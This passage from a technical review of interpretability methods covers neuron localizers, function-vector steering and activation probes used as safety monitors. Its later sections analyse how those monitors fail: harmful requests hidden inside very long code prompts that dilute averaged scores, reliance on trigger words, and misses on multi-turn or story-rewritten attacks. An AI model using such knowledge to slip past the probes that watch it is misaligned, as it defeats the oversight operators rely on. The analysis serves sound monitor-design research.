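Jamaa and colleagues also ablated the units chosen by one localizer and measured the effect on tasks matched to another. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the arithmetic units hurt performance more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the theory-of-mind units were specific to theory of mind. The arithmetic units may support something that all these tasks require, such as following a long text, or ablating them may do more general damage.

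A localizer could also fail because it searches for single units and can easily miss a feature spread over many. If a feature were spread equally over all 4,096 dimensions of an activation, ablating 1% of the units would lower a probe's reading by only 1%. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether single units are special by matching each unit in one model to the most similar unit in another. The matched units had an average correlation of 0.27, which fell to 0.25 when the researchers rotated one model's axes at random. The difference was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models, which suggests that single units carry slightly more meaning than arbitrary directions do.

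Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used many more stories and tested the units on a different kind of task. They generated 100 stories for each condition, based on four human brain-imaging experiments, and built eight localizers from these stories. In the best-matched stories, the two conditions share a text and differ only in the question. In one such text, a player rejects an unfairly low offer caused by a technical fault. The theory-of-mind question is what he believes about the other player, and the control question is how much money he will now have.

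The researchers then ablated up to 1% of the units in 20 models and tested both theory of mind and pragmatics, the understanding of implied meanings such as irony. As a control, they ablated an equal number of units with the smallest absolute difference between the two conditions, which avoids the problem with Jamaa and colleagues' lowest units.

Averaged over models and localizers, ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on both kinds of task, and by slightly more than the control ablation did. The estimated drop on theory-of-mind tasks was 0.25, only 0.06 more than with the control ablation, so most of the drop was not specific to the theory-of-mind units. If these figures are log-odds, as is usual for this kind of regression, an accuracy of 70% would fall to 64.5% with the theory-of-mind units ablated and 65.9% with the control units ablated.

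Tsvilodub and colleagues take the results as suggestive evidence that models use shared mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatics. The evidence that these mechanisms are specific to theory of mind and pragmatics is weak. The effect on pragmatics was not credibly larger than the effect on general language tasks, and for two of the localizers that drove the main result, entity tracking (following where objects are) fell about as much as theory of mind did. The localizer built around communicative intentions, which should be closest to pragmatics, did not produce the predicted difference from its control.

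### Steering across prompt formats

A function vector is a direction computed from prompts that contain examples of a task, such as words with their antonyms. Adding it to a prompt without examples can make the model do the task. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested whether function vectors from one prompt format work in another. The study covered six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 12 tasks, each in eight formats. The antonym formats included "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?"

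Nadaf made each vector by subtracting the average activation on prompts with incorrect examples from the average on prompts with correct ones. There were 56 ordered pairs of formats per task, which gave 4,032 tests of transfer in total. The table shows the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks when steered.

| Task | Same format | Other formats |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.74 | 0.74 |
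| Plural | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Capital of a country | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| English to Spanish | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Function vectors mostly transferred well between formats, and similarity in the formats' style made no significant difference. When transfer was poor, the vector had usually steered poorly in its own format too (the correlation was 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model). Once the task was known, the cosine between two formats' vectors added at most 1.1 percentage points to the explained variance in transfer.

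These accuracies are somewhat inflated because Nadaf reports the best result over all layers and strengths. A more serious problem is that every prompt format already indicates the task. The vector might make the model more likely to do whatever task the prompt indicates, which would help in any format and for any task. Adding the antonym vector to prompts for plurals would test this, but in all 4,032 tests the vector and the prompt come from the same task.

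Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, varied the model instead of the format. They tested steering methods on up to 36 models. For function vectors, which are built from the outputs of selected attention heads, they used 11 word tasks. In only 20% of model-task combinations did steering with the default settings reach 90% of the model's accuracy with five examples. Searching over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised this share to 52%. Some combinations needed far more heads than the method normally uses. For the capitals task in Mistral-7B-v0.3, steering began to work with 128 heads and kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads.

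The two studies are compatible. A function vector that works in one format will probably work in another, but many models and tasks don't yield a good vector. A researcher who tests only the target format can't tell whether a vector failed to transfer or didn't work in the original format either.

### When reading and steering disagree

Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier activation to rank possible next tokens. Steering succeeded where the lens didn't reveal the answer in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, and the reverse happened in 3. On the capitals task in base Llama, steering reached an accuracy of 0.88, but the right token was among the lens's top ten at most 5.6% of the time. Nadaf concludes that function vectors act as instructions for a computation and work through parts of the activation that the lens can't decode.

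Part of this gap may come from the scoring. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token predictions. After steering, the lens still gave the right capital in at most 7.8% of cases, so if the last layer was included, the answer was rarely the next token. The steering score seems to allow for this by counting the right string anywhere in a short output. When the task is to give a word's first letter, an output could pass just by containing that letter.

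The two methods also have different targets, because the vector specifies a task ("give the capital") while the lens tests for an answer ("Paris"). A probe for the task would be a fairer comparison. Li and colleagues' task classifier showed the opposite mismatch by identifying the task even at tokens whose activations couldn't make the model perform it. Whether a task counts as readable therefore depends on the method used to read it.

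The best layer for intervening can also depend on what the direction does. Nadaf's function vectors worked best in early layers, perhaps because the model still has to compute the answer. Wu and colleagues' concept directions, which only have to make certain words more probable, worked best about 80% of the way through the model. A probe may work best at a different layer from either of these.

Some directions work well for reading a feature but badly for steering because the probe's weights cancel noise. In the heartbeat example, the activation is (z + n, n), the best weights are (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). Adding the weights gives (z + n + 1, n − 1), which is the activation for a signal of z + 2 and a heartbeat of n − 1. Steering along the weights therefore changes the heartbeat as well as the signal, while steering along the pattern changes only the signal. This could be why Marks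 and Tegmark's difference-of-means direction changed the model's output so much more than the logistic regression direction did.

A rise in the probe's own score is not evidence that steering worked, so the researcher has to measure the model's output. For steps of the same length, adding the weights raises the score by 1.41 and adding the pattern raises it by only 1, although the pattern makes the cleaner change.

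Changing a single unit's value can also be a poor way to produce a concept, even when the unit detects that concept well. Wu and colleagues forced the units most selective for a concept to high values, which degraded the generated text without producing the concept. The units were also less selective than they first appeared. In one model, the separation between texts with and without the concept fell from about 6 standard deviations to about 2 on new texts.

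### Repeating the intervention in the target task

A causal effect in the localizer task may not carry over to the target task, because the model may use a different direction there. The effect can even reverse, as Lampinen and colleagues found when they steered Gemma after the chakras conversation. A direction that reads well in a new setting also may not steer well there, since Luikham's deception directions transferred better one way between settings for reading and the other way for steering.

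To test whether a truth direction fitted on another task works in conversations, a researcher could first steer the model with a direction fitted on labelled conversations. If steering with the conversation direction does not change the model's answers about what is true, the layer, token or strength may be wrong, and a failure of the transferred direction would be little evidence against it. If the conversation direction does work, the researcher can compare the transferred direction with it at the same strength, and with random directions and a direction for a likely confound, such as how probable the text is. Measuring the quality of the model's answers to unrelated questions would show how much of any effect is general damage.

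## Probes in deployed systems and after model updates

A company that uses a probe to detect dangerous requests to a deployed model can't know in advance how users will phrase them. The company also replaces the model from time to time, and the new model may compute different activations for the same words.

### Detectors of malicious prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones using the activation at the last token of the prompt, in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The benign prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the malicious ones from one of two safety datasets. The probes classified unseen prompts from the same datasets with at least 98.8% accuracy, but detected between 0% and 43% of the malicious prompts in two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

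Each of these collections contains only malicious prompts, so the figures depend on the threshold. In the worst case, a probe in Gemma 3 27B detected no HarmBench prompts but flagged 10% of the prompts in a new benign collection. A shifted threshold can't fully explain this, because a tenth of the benign prompts scored higher than every HarmBench prompt. But the figures don't show how badly the probe ranked the prompts, since they are compatible with any AUROC up to 0.90.

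A simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on unseen prompts from the datasets it was trained on. A probe could therefore succeed on those prompts by using vocabulary alone. Probes on the first layer, where a model has done very little processing, were also 94% to 98% accurate. Wang and colleagues report the collapse on new collections only for the probes, so it is unclear whether the word-count classifier failed as badly.

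Wang and colleagues also had a language model replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the language model also rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes flagged at most 17%. In a separate test, they flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on instructional phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

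The evidence for trigger words is direct, but the test of phrasing doesn't include harmful prompts that the language model has rephrased. If the probes rely only on phrasing, they should miss these prompts too. If they still flag them, they must also respond to content. The harmless versions are also imperfect, because the language model was instructed to choose replacements that look or sound like the original words. Its instructions gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money", which a model could easily treat as a typing error.

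When the researchers asked three of the models whether the original prompts were harmful, 96.5% to 100% of the answers were correct. The models can evidently recognise harmful requests, even though the probes did not pick up this ability from one pair of datasets. But the researchers didn't ask about the harmless versions, so the models might have made some of the same mistakes as the probes.

### From a base model to its successors

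Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, XSTest pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos tested the probes only on types of prompt that were not in the training data. The probes had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931 in four base models, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that used only the text.

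Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger reasoning model, R1. In a preliminary run, distillation changed the activations considerably. Their average cosine similarity to the base model's activations for the same prompts was between 0.79 and 0.96.

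The table gives the AUROC for the distilled models. The last column is the angle between the two models' safety directions. A model's safety direction is the difference between its average activations for unsafe prompts and for safe prompts.

| Base model | Probe on base model | Same probe on distilled model | New probe on distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
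| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The old probes worked about as well on the distilled models as on the base models. In the chat models, the safety direction rotated by 17° to 34° and the AUROC changed by −0.006 to +0.027. The samples are small, and the interval for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes a loss of 0.045 after distillation. Still, the agreement between four families is good evidence that the probes lost little performance.

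The size of the rotation had no clear relation to the change in AUROC. Directions for properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

### How a probe can survive a rotation

Fine-tuning can rotate the direction between two class means without reducing an old probe's accuracy. This happens when it adds a difference along a new axis and leaves the old difference intact. Accuracy falls if the classes also move closer together along the old axis. Suppose the class means in the base model differ by (2, 0), the noise on both axes has a standard deviation of 1, and the probe reads only the first axis. If fine-tuning changes the difference to (2, 1.3), the direction between the means rotates by 33°. The probe's scores stay the same, so its AUROC is 0.92 in both models. A new probe would use both axes and reach 0.95.

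Tsatsos's results fit this explanation. In all eight successors, a new probe did better than the original probe had on the base model, which suggests training had made the classes easier to separate.

In the example, the old probe keeps 84% of the new probe's class separation (measured in standard deviations of the score), which is the cosine of 33°. In the distilled models, it kept 88% to 98%, although the cosines were only 0.82 to 0.86. The old probe could keep this much if the added difference lies along a noisy axis, where it helps a new probe little. If the second axis in the example had a standard deviation of 2, the new probe would reach only 0.93, and the old probe would keep 95% of the new probe's separation. Tsatsos treats this comparison as exploratory because it rests on four families.

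Even if the old Llama probe had kept only the share that the cosine predicts, its AUROC on the distilled model would have been 0.89, compared with 0.93 for the new probe.

### The same probes on other prompts

Tsatsos also tested the probes on 2,474 prompts from two other benchmarks: 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful, 655 toxic prompts and 500 ordinary instructions. The base probes distinguished the toxic prompts from the benign prompts that sound harmful with an AUROC of 0.669 to 0.840, while a text-only classifier reached 0.640. The Llama probe outperformed the classifier by only 0.03. The probes therefore probably respond partly to the appearance of harm.

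Changing the prompts reduced probe performance much more than changing the model did. The new prompts lowered the AUROC by roughly 0.09 to 0.24 in the base models. Distillation then changed it by −0.015 to +0.042 on the same prompts.

The thresholds were less stable than the rankings. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding benign prompts in the base models, but 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. A company that checked only the AUROC after such an update would miss this increase in false alarms. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, a 2026 benchmark that covers twelve kinds of update, sensibly also measures calibration error, which is large when a probe's scores no longer match the true probabilities.

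Thresholds also failed to carry over between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the new set, even though the same probes ranked toxic prompts above ordinary instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.944. Poor threshold transfer could also explain some of the very low detection rates that Wang and colleagues found.

### Short and long inputs

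Google DeepMind encountered a different problem when developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash because training on long ones takes a lot of compute. They then hid harmful requests in prompts filled with computer code. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

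| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Benign long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
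| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a long text dilutes a short attack. If each attack token scores 5 and each token of ordinary code scores −1, the average for 500 tokens of each is 2. With the same 500 attack tokens and 900,000 tokens of code, the average is −0.997, almost the same as for code alone. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but this did little to prevent dilution in prompts much longer than those it was trained on.

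Taking the highest score avoids dilution but gives a long prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe, a benign prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger it 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues compromised in their further experiments by computing an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and taking the highest. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

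The two linear probes learn their weights in the same way and differ only in how they combine the scores. The second probe's low miss rate shows that individual tokens of a long attack still received high scores. The first probe's failure was therefore not due to Gemini no longer encoding attacks along the same direction, though a researcher who looked only at the 99.1% could easily have concluded that it was.

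The training data included benign cybersecurity requests, such as questions about how a past breach happened. This is probably one reason why the probe with ten-token windows flagged only 6.7% of such requests in the test, a far lower rate than Wang and colleagues' probes had on harmless prompts. The probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

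The same probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, so if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, about one flagged prompt in 80 would be an attack. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They found that sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty was large. Google DeepMind has used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

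### Synthetic training data and real messages

Privacy can prevent developers from training a probe on the messages it will read. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes probes that find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the probes only on synthetic messages in English and Japanese and tested them on real ones. The probes read activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside the main model.

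Goodfire compared probes on raw activations with probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a few active features out of 32,768. Both kinds lost accuracy on real messages, but the sparse-autoencoder probes lost considerably less. Rakuten deployed them. In a comparison with Llama itself, the best probe had an F1 score of 96%, while Llama scored 51% when asked to find the personal data. (F1 combines the share of personal data found with the share of detections that are correct.)

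This is a company's account of its own product, and it includes some less favourable results. A smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task matched the probes at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and beat them when partial matches counted. On English text alone, raw activations worked better than the sparse features.

The advantage of sparse features may also be specific to this task. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested detectors of prompt attacks on datasets left out of training, and probes on raw activations did better (AUROC 0.912) than sparse-autoencoder probes (0.838). Goodfire's probes classify single tokens, some of them in Japanese, which could explain the difference.

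Goodfire also split messages into sections of at most 128 tokens, partly because activations tend to grow in length as the context gets longer. This also avoids the very long inputs that caused problems for the Gemini probes.

### Two standards for a probe

A probe used as a monitor must give reliable scores on the traffic it processes, at the threshold its operator uses. A scientific claim that a probe detects a particular feature requires its scores to track that feature. Rakuten's probes can work as monitors even if they mainly respond to the typical format of an email address or phone number. Users have little reason to disguise their own phone numbers, so the format should remain a useful cue.

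In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, using synthetic messages to Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health, and the average AUROC was above 0.91. But a probe also flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". The probe responded at least partly to alarming words, even though the researchers had filtered out training examples whose stakes could be guessed from a single word.

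If few users write about emergency exits, this error hardly affects the monitor. It matters more for the claim that the probe detects how much is at stake. GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data, so the probe may have learned what GPT-4o considers high-stakes. That is enough for an operator who agrees with GPT-4o, as human annotators largely did. The researchers dropped ambiguous examples, so the AUROC would probably be lower on unfiltered traffic.

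The first linear probe for Gemini comes close to the reverse case. On short prompts, it caught 86% of attacks and flagged 11% of benign cybersecurity requests, so it was detecting more than the topic. The moving-average version showed that the probe's direction still responded to attacks inside long prompts. However, the original probe missed almost all attacks in long prompts, which made it useless as a monitor for them. A claim about the direction could still hold despite this failure, but it would need stronger evidence, such as results on attacks and benign requests with matched wording.

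A probe used as a monitor also needs a much higher AUROC than one used to support a scientific claim. The best probe from McKenzie and colleagues caught only 43% of high-stakes messages at a threshold that flagged 1% of the others. If probe scores are Gaussian with equal spread in both classes, catching 90% while still flagging 1% of the others requires an AUROC of about 0.995. An AUROC of 0.85 could be good evidence for a scientific claim if the test ruled out the plausible confounds.

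The standards are harder to separate when users want to avoid detection. A probe that relies on phrasing may work on ordinary traffic, but an attacker can make the same harmful request in different words. A monitor for attacks so benefits from tracking the harmful content itself, while Rakuten's monitor can more safely rely on surface form.

Improving a monitor can weaken the claim that its probe tracks the same feature across tasks. McKenzie and colleagues found that further training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the target dataset improved their probes. Such training can correct a poor direction, but it can also teach the probe cues that predict the label only in that dataset. Testing on more examples from the same dataset would show the improvement but not which of these changes produced it.
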